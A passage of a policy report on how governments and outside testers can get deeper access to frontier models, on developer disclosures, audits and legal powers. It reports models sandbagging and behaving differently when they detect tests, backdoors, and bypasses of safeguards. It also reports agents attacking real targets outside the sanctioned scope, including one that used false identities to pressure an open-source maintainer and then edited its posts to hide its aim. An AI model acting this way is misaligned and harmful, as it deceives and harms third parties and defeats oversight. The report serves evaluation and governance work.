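Anthropic needed to see everything the government had seen. Officials could have given Anthropic Amazon's full report with the transcripts, in confidence, instead of describing it over the telephone. The transcripts would have been most useful with a count of the failed attempts, to show how reliable the technique was, and a list of the tasks for which it had not worked, to show how broadly it applied.

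A comparison with other models could then have measured the marginal capability. There were only a few flaws and one exploit, so CAISI and Anthropic could probably have run the same tasks on two or three public models within a day. If they had agreed in advance on the prompts and the number of attempts, neither could have objected to the result.

A harder test would have shown whether the bypass gave access to the abilities that made Mythos 5 dangerous. ExploitBench was suitable because Anthropic already had scores for it, and Mythos 5 had got nearly twice as far as Opus 4.8. Testers could have applied Amazon's technique to Fable 5 with fallback turned off, so that Opus 4.8 couldn't do the tasks instead. A score near Mythos 5's would have supported the government's position. If the safeguards had still stopped nearly every attempt, Anthropic's description of the bypass as narrow would have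 been much more credible.

Anthropic could also have checked the suspicion about China. It kept Fable 5's customer data for 30 days, partly to investigate bypasses, and the model had been on sale for only three days. The company could have searched its records for the technique without officials revealing the source of their suspicion. Finding nothing would not have been conclusive, since an attacker might have varied the wording, but a match would have given both sides a specific account to examine.

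Officials could not have learned from any of this how likely someone was to find a worse bypass the following week. Testers can estimate how much effort it takes to find one by trying, as FAR.AI did in July. To judge how much harm a bypass could do, they also need to know what the model can do without safeguards.

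## Testing with safeguards removed and with access to the model's internals

Testers who want to know what a hosted model can do without its safeguards need a special account from the developer. The developer can switch off the classifiers for that account, connect it to a differently trained version of the model, or return information that ordinary customers never receive. Each step lets testers answer more questions, but it also gives a thief or a dishonest tester something more valuable to take.

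### Filters off, refusals off, reasoning in full

Switching off the classifiers is the smallest step. The testers use the same weights as customers, but the service no longer blocks their requests or passes them to a weaker model. If they run the same tasks with the classifiers on and off, they can measure how much the classifiers stop. The model may still refuse requests, because the effects of its refusal training are in the weights. The main danger is that anyone who breaks into the testers' account gets a frontier model without classifiers.

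Testing a helpful-only model removes the refusals too, because its developer left out the training that produces them. With only its classifiers off, the invented model from earlier, which solves 60 of 100 attack tasks with all its safeguards off, might solve 45, refuse 20 and fail 35. Testing the helpful-only version would show that it could solve 15 of the 20 it refused. This assumes that the two versions are otherwise equally able, which isn't certain, since their training differed. A helpful-only model is therefore good evidence of underlying capability but a poor guide to how the model on sale behaves. It is also riskier to give testers access to, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious tester could use one to help with a real cyberattack.

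Testers need the model's raw reasoning to explain a failure, but developers hide it from customers to make distillation harder. This reasoning is also becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its reasoning better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without being detected. This doesn't show that Astra does so unprompted, but a government can no longer treat innocent-looking reasoning as proof that the model tried its best.

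Testers can learn more if they can edit a model's reasoning as well as read it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes such an experiment with OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed the passages in which o3 speculated about being tested, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A model may therefore behave well in a test partly because it recognises the test.

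### Probabilities, further training and internal signals

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the service's software then picks one. Testers who see only the chosen token have to estimate the model's chance of success from repeated attempts, but access to the probabilities sometimes lets them read that chance directly.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of choosing the right letter on each of 100 multiple-choice questions. If the tester asks each question once, the score will probably be between 40 and 60. If the tester can also see the probability the model assigns to each letter, they can calculate the expected score of 50 without repeating any questions. This helps a laboratory that is short of time or has a tight rate limit. It helps less when the model reasons before answering, because the probability of the final letter depends on the reasoning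 it happened to write, and even less with a long hacking task that the model could complete in many different ways. Sharing token probabilities also means that outsiders can use them to work out the model's size and parts of its design.

Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that no prompt has elicited, including ones a model is hiding, as in the sandbagging experiment by Taylor and colleagues. It also shows how easily someone could train the refusals away, which matters if the developer plans to sell fine-tuning or if a thief takes the weights. Both uses require a fine-tuning service that doesn't screen the testers' training data for dangerous material. The fine-tuned model may be more dangerous than the original, and the testers' data and methods would help an attacker if they leaked.

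The deepest access covers activations and gradients. Activations are the numbers that pass through the model as it works, and gradients show how its output would change after a slight change to an input, an activation or a weight. Testers can build a probe by giving the model some prompts that look like tests and others that look like ordinary use, then finding a pattern in the activations that distinguishes the two. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview using probes and a tool that puts activations into words. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic found evaluation awareness that the model didn't mention at a rate of 6.5%, and evaluation awareness that it did mention at a rate of 0.8%.

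If testers can also change the activations, they can suppress that pattern and see whether the model behaves differently. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. Gradients help testers find inputs that defeat the safeguards far more efficiently than guessing. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) explains that gradients can also help expose a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Developers have most reason to guard access to gradients, because a tester might use it to reconstruct parts of the model.

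This access also doesn't guarantee an answer. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning a suspect model helped the testers more than examining its internals did.

### Three levels of access

The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside testers but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues proposed a definition in January 2026. They consider access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed for testing separately, then combine the three into access levels.

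| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Answers and raw reasoning, a helpful-only version, classifiers on or off | Minimal | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also token probabilities, fine-tuning and the classifiers' responses | Substantial | At least 20 business days | Large gains in capability |
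| AL3 (white-box) | Also activations, gradients and full access to the classifiers | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

Even AL1 gives testers far more access than an ordinary customer gets, so a government that tests Fable 5 through a paid account has less access than the lowest level Charnock and colleagues consider appropriate. They think developers could already offer AL2 safely, using controlled interfaces and confidentiality agreements. They based the levels on public information about what testers receive and acknowledge that others may read the Code differently.

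Deeper access helps little if testers don't have time to use it. Token probabilities can partly make up for a short test because they reduce the number of attempts testers need, but fine-tuning and work on activations usually take longer. Documents can't replace access either. Charnock and colleagues point out that testers who can see only the model's answers would struggle to find a backdoor even with the full training data.

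### When a safeguards-off model is enough

Researchers from Apollo Research, MIT, Harvard and other institutions have made the general case for giving auditors deeper access to models. According to Apollo Research's summary, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), they argued that a model's answers alone seldom let an auditor predict how it will behave in new situations or explain how to correct a fault. Auditors can be more confident in a model's good behaviour if they know it behaves well for the right reason. To address developers' fear of theft, the researchers suggested letting auditors work in a secure room.

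Apollo Research made a narrower case in May 2026, based on newer evidence that leading models often recognise when they are being tested, and that some do so without mentioning it in their reasoning. Apollo therefore wants outside testers to have access to at least a model's raw reasoning and activations, fine-tuning, and versions with fewer safeguards. It also wants them to get an equivalent of any access the developer's own staff used to judge the model, unless the developer can show that outside testers don't need it.

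Apollo Research's argument concerns loss of control, where AI systems act beyond anyone's control, but many governments are more immediately worried about misuse. An official might reasonably say that, to find out whether a model can help someone write an exploit, testers need only a version that doesn't refuse. If that version breaks into a test network, testers can believe the result without studying the model's activations. An attacker using the model's API can't see the activations either.

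The objection is sound when the model succeeds, but much weaker when it fails. The failure might be due to poor elicitation or sandbagging, and fine-tuning is the best available way to check. A model that underperformed only when it detected a test could still perform well for a criminal. The objection doesn't apply to a model's propensities, because a test of what a model does unasked is of little use if the model behaves differently when tested.

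A government could therefore begin by asking for a helpful-only model with the classifiers off, which would let it answer many questions about misuse at the lowest risk. If the model fails a test and an important decision depends on that failure, the government has good reason to ask for fine-tuning as well. It needs activations mainly to investigate deception and other propensities. Parity with the developer's own testers would help settle disputes over these requests, because a developer that relied on activations to reassure itself would find it hard to argue that outside testers don't need them.

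### What American and British testers receive

CAISI had agreements with five American developers by May 2026, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. NIST says in its announcement that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. The announcement doesn't mention fine-tuning, token probabilities or activations. Officials from across government can take part in the tests, and the agreements allow work in classified environments. A weapons laboratory, for instance, could then set questions based on secret knowledge without publishing them.

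Tests of a model with its safeguards fully removed measure its underlying capability. Results from a model with "reduced" safeguards are harder to interpret. If the developer switched off the classifiers but left the refusal training in place, the score could be well below that capability, so a report needs to specify which safeguards remained in place.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also given CAISI and UK AISI several versions of their classifiers, the classifiers' scores, and details of known weaknesses. Testers used these to look for ways past the safeguards. This helps estimate reachable capability, which a test with the safeguards off cannot measure.

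Britain's institute publishes more of its results. On 1 December 2026 it reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted attack route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* says the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes make a true success rate below about 78% implausible by the usual 5% standard. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives that model's median cost and time as $168 and 15.4 hours.

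The result measures the models' underlying capability, because the institute had disabled the safeguards. It may overstate what the models can do, because a mistake in the network's router let them reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside, no security team was watching, and one of the standard Windows protections was off. It may also understate their ability, since better tools, larger budgets or human guidance could have improved their performance. The institute can therefore say that these models can take over a small, well-protected network after getting a foothold, but not that they could take over a defended company's network from the outside.

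In September, the institute gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated security test with the developer's cyber classifiers off and watched for attacks on software outside the permitted targets. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack (planting harmful code in software that others rely on) in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

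These percentages measure propensity, because nobody had asked for the attacks. They also show that Astra could carry out such an attack in the simulation, but an equally capable model that stayed within the rules would score zero. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. When the institute rewrote the instructions to permit only listed local targets, Astra still occasionally attacked other targets.

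OpenAI's own tests were more favourable to Astra, which received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. The two findings could both be right, because attacking someone can help a model complete a hard hacking task but rarely helps with ordinary programming. A propensity measured in one kind of work may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour in another. The institute also warned that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

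### When tests reached the open internet

Removing the safeguards also removes protection for people outside the laboratory. In July 2026 UK AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks, with the developers' cyber classifiers off and access to the real internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. (An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using software tools.)

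In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. After someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. The institute's security staff first noticed the activity because data was leaving the test system through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. They ended all the runs within about an hour.

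Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. These are not reliable rates of misbehaviour, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent's misbehaviour could make it easier for the next to misbehave. For example, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. OpenAI (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

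The institute had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had not told them to leave outside systems alone, and in some runs an error in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete within its limits. But some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Willison was not surprised that agents with open internet access and no cyber classifiers attacked real targets.

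A separate incident shows that forbidding internet access isn't enough. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, told models that they had no internet connection, but an error in its setup gave them one. The target's made-up name happened to match a real website's address, and a model broke into that site.

A laboratory that switches off a developer's safeguards has to provide its own. In general terms, it needs to:

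- block network connections by default and allow only those that the test requires
- monitor agents as they work, with the power to stop them immediately
- state which systems are in scope and check that agents can solve the task without leaving it
- remove accounts, passwords and files between runs
- agree in advance whom to notify if something goes wrong

UK AISI has adopted the first three of these measures in some form. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that UK AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off. That is safer, but it can hide an ability that depends on finding tools or information online. Testers can partly make up for this by putting the tools a model is likely to need inside the simulated network beforehand.

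Containment also affects what access a government can expect. After the July incidents, OpenAI said it would review how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. A developer has a good reason to refuse a helpful-only model to a laboratory that can't contain it, so a government that wants deeper access may first have to spend money on its own security.

### Deeper access without the weights

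Testers can use all of these forms of access without a copy of the weights. In the simplest arrangement, the model stays on the developer's servers, and testers use a remote interface that lets them switch off classifiers, get token probabilities or start a fine-tuning run. To analyze activations, they could submit a small program that applies a probe inside the model and returns only the probe's score. Tlaie and Farrell call this "de facto white-box" access, because testers can run their own analysis without copying the model.

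The developer can limit how much data leaves its servers. If a model has a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, and the interface returns at most 10 megabytes a day, copying all the weights would take 100,000 days, or about 274 years. A tester might still infer something about the model's design from much less data, so the developer would also want to record the requests and restrict which analyses the interface allows.

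Remote interfaces are more mature for some kinds of access than for others. Developers already use them to offer models with classifiers turned off, and some have previously given outsiders fine-tuning access and token probabilities. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside tester had piloted white-box access to a closed model as of January 2026. Still, the method is not merely speculative, because researchers routinely study activations in open-weight models.

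Testers can also work on the developer's premises, using its computers in a guarded room. This needs no new technology, and inspectors in other industries already work under escort and with screened staff. On-site testing suits short, sensitive tests of activations or gradients. Tlaie and Farrell preferred it for security but considered mandatory visits unfeasible in 2025, because no international body oversees them and states may resist foreign inspectors for fear of espionage. Voluntary visits avoid that problem. However, a government that uses secret test questions may not want to enter them into a developer's computers.

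A secure enclave could let a government test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to the developer. An enclave is a part of a computer whose hardware prevents even the machine's owner from reading what happens inside. The developer would send in encrypted weights, and the government would send in an encrypted test. Both would release their decryption keys only after the hardware had proved which program was running. The program would then run the test and send out the agreed results.

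Enclaves are less mature than the other two arrangements for this purpose. In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell considered them the most promising technical way to keep such data private, but didn't know whether they could handle models with billions of weights. In 2026 Charnock and colleagues listed enclaves among the existing safeguards, but said privacy-preserving tools still had to become more efficient and easier to operate before testers could rely on them at scale. Homomorphic encryption, which would let a computer run the model without decrypting it, is much further from practical use with large models.

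### Access by permission

Most of this access is voluntary, so the developer decides how much to give and when to stop. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers had only days to study a model, and that testers often shared a single rate-limited account. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on developers' "good side". They may therefore hesitate to publish an embarrassing result or ask for fine-tuning, even if the developer never threatens them.

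A government institute has more standing than a small non-profit, but it can lose access for political reasons. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with UK AISI before release. It had reversed that request by October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), which relays the newspaper's report. Britain's early access thus depended on the US government as well as the developers.

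Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money. Because CAISI has stopped publishing its research, outsiders can't check whether its findings have changed.

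## What developers can disclose, and how it can be checked

A developer can tell a government a lot about a hosted model without giving it a special account. The developer has usually run its own tests, knows which version it is serving, and can log the requests its classifiers block. Some of this information would help the government interpret scores from tests it runs through its own customer account. Other information could make those tests unnecessary, if the government could verify it.

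### Seven facts worth asking for

In the table below, a cleared tester is someone outside the company whom the developer or a government has vetted to handle dangerous details.

| Disclosure | Question it answers | Secret it could expose | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results before and after safeguards | How much of a low score is due to the safeguards? | What a stolen copy could do | Public: a summary. Regulator: full scores |
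| Elicitation methods and sample sizes | Did the testers try hard enough? | Prompts and tools that bring out dangerous abilities | Public: budgets and number of attempts. Cleared tester: prompts and tools |
| Exact model version | Is the tested model the one on sale? | Timing of internal changes | Anyone who runs or quotes a test |
| Log of refused and rerouted requests | Which model answered each task? | Where the filters react | The customer who ran the test |
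| Classifier error rates | How often do the filters miss attacks or block honest work? | Subjects on which the filters are weak | Public: overall rates. Regulator: rates by subject |
| Known bypasses | What can an attacker get today? | Working attacks | Public: number and severity. Cleared tester: methods |
| Differences between public and trusted-customer versions | Which customers does a result apply to? | Which accounts are worth stealing | Public: an outline. Regulator: exact settings |

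The version label and the log are the easiest things for developers to provide. A tester with a complete log can calculate the range that contains the model's true score, as described earlier. The version label should change whenever the weights or the safeguards change, so that officials can tell when an old result no longer applies.

An error rate is useful only if the developer defines what it measures. Anthropic reports that Fable 5, used through the API, refused 0.01% of a set of sensitive but harmless prompts. But Opus 4.8 could answer in Fable 5's place during that test, so a prompt that a classifier diverted probably didn't count as refused. The prompts also covered 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy, so a security firm would still need the rate for its own kind of work.

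Results for the public model may not apply to other versions. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic separately assessed Claude Gov, its version for government customers, and a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals. A ministry that buys Claude Gov needs the Claude Gov assessment more than any test of the public model.

Charnock and colleagues add training data and deployment settings to the list of useful disclosures. A poor virology score, for instance, is easier to believe if the developer removed virology papers from the training data. Their paper defines three access levels. For a developer's internal tests, the "minimal" level provides brief assurances about the results, "substantial" adds methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals, and "comprehensive" adds full reports and transcripts.

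### The case for reporting both results

In March 2025 Bowen and colleagues argued that developers should report test results from both before and after they apply safeguards. The right decision depends on both sets of results, since the first estimates the harm someone could do with unrestricted access to the model and the second shows whether the service refuses dangerous requests.

| | Safeguards refuse reliably | Safeguards often fail |
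|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | Probably safe now, but the next model will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous ability found | May be safe through an API if the developer guards the weights | Not safe to release in any form yet |

If a model is too weak to be dangerous, a developer could reasonably decide to release it without measuring its refusals. Bowen and colleagues argue that the refusal rate is still worth measuring because it also shows whether the developer's safeguards will be ready for a stronger model.

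The paper illustrated the argument with four models of the time. The researchers couldn't get pre-mitigation versions, so they estimated ability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that rarely triggered refusals. They then had a model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a filter judged unsafe. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests and o1 with only 10–15%. A test of chemistry knowledge alone would have made the two look equally risky.

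With 39 requests, 10–15% is only four to six answers, so the experiment can't rank o1 against the two other models that complied about as rarely. The gap between o1 and GPT-4o, however, is unlikely to be due to chance. A regulator who considers 60% accuracy unacceptable would conclude that GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards before any release, while one who accepts anything up to 80% could allow all four models to go on sale. The test can't show which threshold is right, and Bowen and colleagues don't present their figures as definitive.

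Their survey of company practice found only one good example, OpenAI's safety document for o1, which compared the model before and after safeguards in detail. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of its models without specifying how often they refused, and did not report results with safeguards on. Google had tested only the safeguarded Gemini 1.5, although customers could fine-tune it on any data they liked and so remove the safeguards. Meta summed up its weapons tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence that didn't say which version it had tested. In Meta's cyber tests, models supposedly running "without guardrails" still refused some requests. Outside testers, including METR and the British institute, had mostly tested models with safeguards on.

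Bowen and colleagues therefore want a common definition of a pre-mitigation model as one that helps with every request it can. They also ask developers to test how easily someone can get around the safeguards. In the earlier invented example, a developer would report all three figures: 60 tasks with safeguards off, 5 for an ordinary customer and 25 for a determined attacker.

At a minimum, the public would learn whether a model had crossed set danger thresholds. A government institute would receive the full methods and results in confidence and write a public summary. Bowen and colleagues would also require developers to give government safety agencies access to pre-mitigation models. They concede that a developer without a helpful-only model would have to make one for these tests and then protect it from theft.

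### System cards in 2026

By June 2026 practice had improved. In the joint system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic says which model it used for each test. It ran the cyber tests on Mythos 5 with all safeguards off. In one test, Mythos 5 wrote a complete working exploit for Firefox in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%), compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The card gives the number of attempts, the scoring rules and the software setup, so a specialist can judge how hard the test was.

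Anthropic then attacked Fable 5's safeguards with an automated system built on a helpful-only model. It used short tasks that weaker models could usually complete, so that a failure would point to the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. The attacker completed 5% of the tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards. These tasks differed from those in the capability tests, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly, but together they show that the model was dangerous and that its safeguards were hard to get past.

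The card also reports findings unfavorable to Anthropic. UK AISI's testers got past the cyber safeguards for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes obtain several steps of an attack, though not reliably a whole one. A public contest produced roughly 100,000 attempts and only two successful bypasses, each limited to one task. Anthropic discloses two limits that weaken this evidence. The contestants attacked Opus 4.8, which had similar safeguards, and they had no API access with which to automate their attempts.

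Anthropic's judgment on biological and chemical weapons is much harder to check. A model crosses its CB-2 threshold if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross this threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

The strongest evidence on the other side came from a crop-protection exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, used Mythos 5 to design a defence against an engineered plant disease. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists beat all three teams with specialist biologists. Expert graders estimated that the work, which took 16 hours, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic gave more weight to experts' findings that the model rarely produced original ideas and that it continued with plans after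 identifying flaws in them.

An outsider can follow this reasoning in the card but can't regrade the teams' work from it. The experts also mostly tested an earlier helpful-only version rather than the model on sale. Anthropic expected the two to perform similarly but did not compare them directly.

The same difficulty recurred in September with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic again released alongside a more heavily safeguarded public version. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* tries to check the CB-2 judgment using only public evidence. The reviewers agreed that the model probably didn't cross the threshold, but they thought the judgment might depend on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. They also found no sign that any outside organisation had checked the judgment. Their agreement adds little confirmation because they had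 to rely on the evidence Anthropic chose to publish.

Developers also save effort by comparing a new model with an older one. In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic begins its risk assessment by noting that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5. This is sensible if the earlier assessment was right, but any mistake in it carries over to the new one. A model that is no better overall could also still be better at one dangerous task. A government with limited staff should check the card for a developer's most capable model first, since later cards may rely on it.

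OpenAI publishes shorter cards than Anthropic, and the blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, called its card for that model "stingy" after reading two of Anthropic's. But length is a poor measure of candour. OpenAI's much older card for o1 included the before-and-after comparison that Anthropic's cards lacked at the time, and OpenAI acknowledged in its card for GPT-6 Astra that the model could underperform undetected when told to. A better way to compare cards is to pick a score and check whether each card reports the model version, the safeguards in force, the number of attempts and the budget.

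The biology scores that are easiest to interpret may be the least informative about weapons, because they come from tests of knowledge alone. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question sets were the only biological tests with clearly interpretable results, usually because example questions were public. These question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

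### From a developer's word to an audit

Even a detailed and honest card can be wrong. On 25 June Anthropic corrected the Fable 5 card, which had described a change in how Anthropic graded one test, although the published scores came from runs without that change. Someone could have discovered this error by checking the records, but not by reading the card alone.

A developer's claim in a card is an assertion, the weakest form of proof. An attestation is a formal statement that a specific claim is true, preferably signed by someone answerable for it. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This guards against a company letting a tester publish favorable findings while withholding unfavorable results of its own.

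The value of an attestation depends on its wording and on what happens if it is false. Wording such as "does not contradict" is open to interpretation. A statement such as "no version of this model solved more than 62% of our cyber tasks before 1 June" would be harder for a company to evade, because a single record could prove it false.

Inspecting the records gives stronger proof, as METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows. In the report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic wrote that none of them believed it met this threshold.

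It was already public that five of the 16 had at first given answers that suggested a higher risk, and that Anthropic had questioned them again. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the claim about "none" was inaccurate. METR expected Anthropic to correct it. METR also saw the questionnaire, on which the lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was nearly zero.

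METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating any dangerous field of research. A government needs to know both METR's conclusion about the risk and its assessment of the evidence, because a poor survey gives little reason to trust the next one, even if its conclusion was right. Inspection is also limited because the developer chooses what to hand over. For example, METR received only summaries of the follow-up conversations with employees.

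A government can also repeat a sample of the developer's tests. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 60% of 500 tasks, and a laboratory reruns 50 of them, chosen at random after the developer has committed to the result. If the reported score is right, the rerun should usually score between 46% and 74%. A score of 35% would need explaining, but 50% could be due to chance. The laboratory must use the same model version, safeguards and budget, or the two scores won't be comparable. Even a perfect match shows only that the developer reported its results accurately, and the tests may still be too easy or too short.

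In an independent audit, an outside body chooses what to examine and judges it against a standard set beforehand. The auditor can ask for records the developer didn't offer, run new tests, and publish its conclusion without the developer's permission. Some American states have begun to require disclosure or audits by law.

Audits are especially useful for rare events, which random checks tend to miss. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a filtering gap that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. The company had a model search the affected conversations for harmful biology, and the model flagged 1,197. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate safety testing by others, and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the safety-testing conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

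Anthropic was candid about the gap, and wrote that an attacker could probably have got hired by one of its contractors. But the result is still the company's claim about its own logs. If four of the 378 safety-testing conversations had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have had only about a 28% chance of including any of them. The flagging model could also have missed harmful conversations among the millions it didn't flag. An auditor could test this by planting known harmful conversations in the logs and counting how many the model flags.

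### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Their main advantage is that they could see test results as they came in. METR's review, by contrast, began in March 2026 and took more than seven weeks, and the model was already on sale by the time it ended. Embedded evaluators could also notice worrying test results that do not appear in the system card.

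The promise is worth little without suitable terms, and METR's experience shows which ones matter most. Anthropic could veto publication of the whole review. It didn't use the veto or remove anything, and METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive details. An embedded evaluator bound by a veto could discover a serious danger and be unable to tell a government about it. A regulator relying on embedded evaluators should therefore ask whether they:

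- can see raw results and choose what to examine
- can report to the regulator without the company's permission
- have a fixed term, so that the company can't remove them for an unwelcome finding
- may say publicly when the company has refused them something

People who spend every day with a company's staff may also come to share its assumptions. Rotating them between companies would help, but it would worry developers. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work with several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

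### Does disclosure help attackers?

Some disclosures would help attackers. They could follow a published list of working bypasses, or use a filter's exact thresholds to work out how far to tone down a request. Anthropic published its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) in redacted form for this reason, and also withheld proprietary information and analysis it was still refining.

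Readers of a redacted report can't tell whether a missing passage would help an attacker or embarrass the company. A reader cleared to see the missing passages can judge this, and can tell the public whether they change the conclusion without revealing what they say. In an earlier review, METR received a version of an Anthropic report with five passages that the public version left out.

Developers can often usefully disclose a result without the method behind it. Anthropic's account of UK AISI's testing gives the time it took to get past Fable 5's safeguards, but not how the testers did it. Officials can use that figure without knowing the method, which is what attackers would mainly want. Developers can also fix a bypass before they announce it.

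Publishing only results still carries some risk. News that a safeguard was broken within hours may encourage others to try, and thieves can infer from a high exploit score that the weights are worth stealing. But a capable intelligence service probably assumes this already, while a hospital or a small government may not. Sharing confidential material such as transcripts is more dangerous, because each additional copy could be stolen. A regulator that needs to read transcripts could do so on the developer's premises and take away only its conclusions.

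### Do published scores reward weak testing?

Suppose two developers have equally capable models. One allows 50 million tokens per attempt and reports that its model solved 30% of a set of attack tasks. The other allows 2 million tokens and reports 5%. Newspapers call the second model safer, and a rule that imposes extra duties above 20% applies only to the first developer, even though it tested its model more thoroughly.

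This is the more serious of the two objections, because keeping the scores confidential doesn't answer it. A developer has the same reason to test weakly if only a regulator sees the result. The minimum that Bowen and colleagues would accept is publishing only whether a model crossed a threshold, but this could make matters worse by hiding the budget.

Developers can test a model weakly without intending to. For example, Anthropic compared its models with human specialists on a task that involved predicting and designing RNA sequences. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. They asked Anthropic to give the model more compute, show how its score changed with the compute budget, or justify the limit.

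Regulators could ask for the same thing with every dangerous-capability score. They shouldn't count a low score as a pass if it was still rising when the budget ran out. They could also rerun some of the tasks with better tools and a larger budget. In the example, a regulator that gave the second model 50 million tokens would find that it also solved about 30% of the tasks. The extra duties would then apply to both developers, and the second would have gained nothing by testing with a smaller budget.

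## What governments can ask for and what they can compel

A regulator that wants a developer's full test scores, or a version of its model without safeguards, can ask for them, sign an agreement, attach a condition to something the developer wants, rely on a legal duty, or open an investigation. Each option is roughly more forceful than the one before, but more force doesn't always bring deeper access. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested several developers' models with safeguards off, although it can't compel developers to do anything, while California can penalise a developer, but only over documents and reports.

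| Instrument | Example | What it can reach | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol | Whatever the developer offers | No legal penalty |
| Voluntary agreement | Early access under the US executive order of June 2026 | Underlying capability, if the terms include a version without safeguards | The government goes without |
| Condition of doing business | A purchase contract or an export licence | Underlying capability, if the condition requires it | The developer loses the sale or the market |
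| Legal duty | California's SB 53 | Documents | Civil penalties |
| Investigation | The Federal Trade Commission's probe | Mainly documents and answers | A court can order compliance |
| Investigation with a right to test | Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act | Documents and the model itself | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |

### Requests with no law behind them

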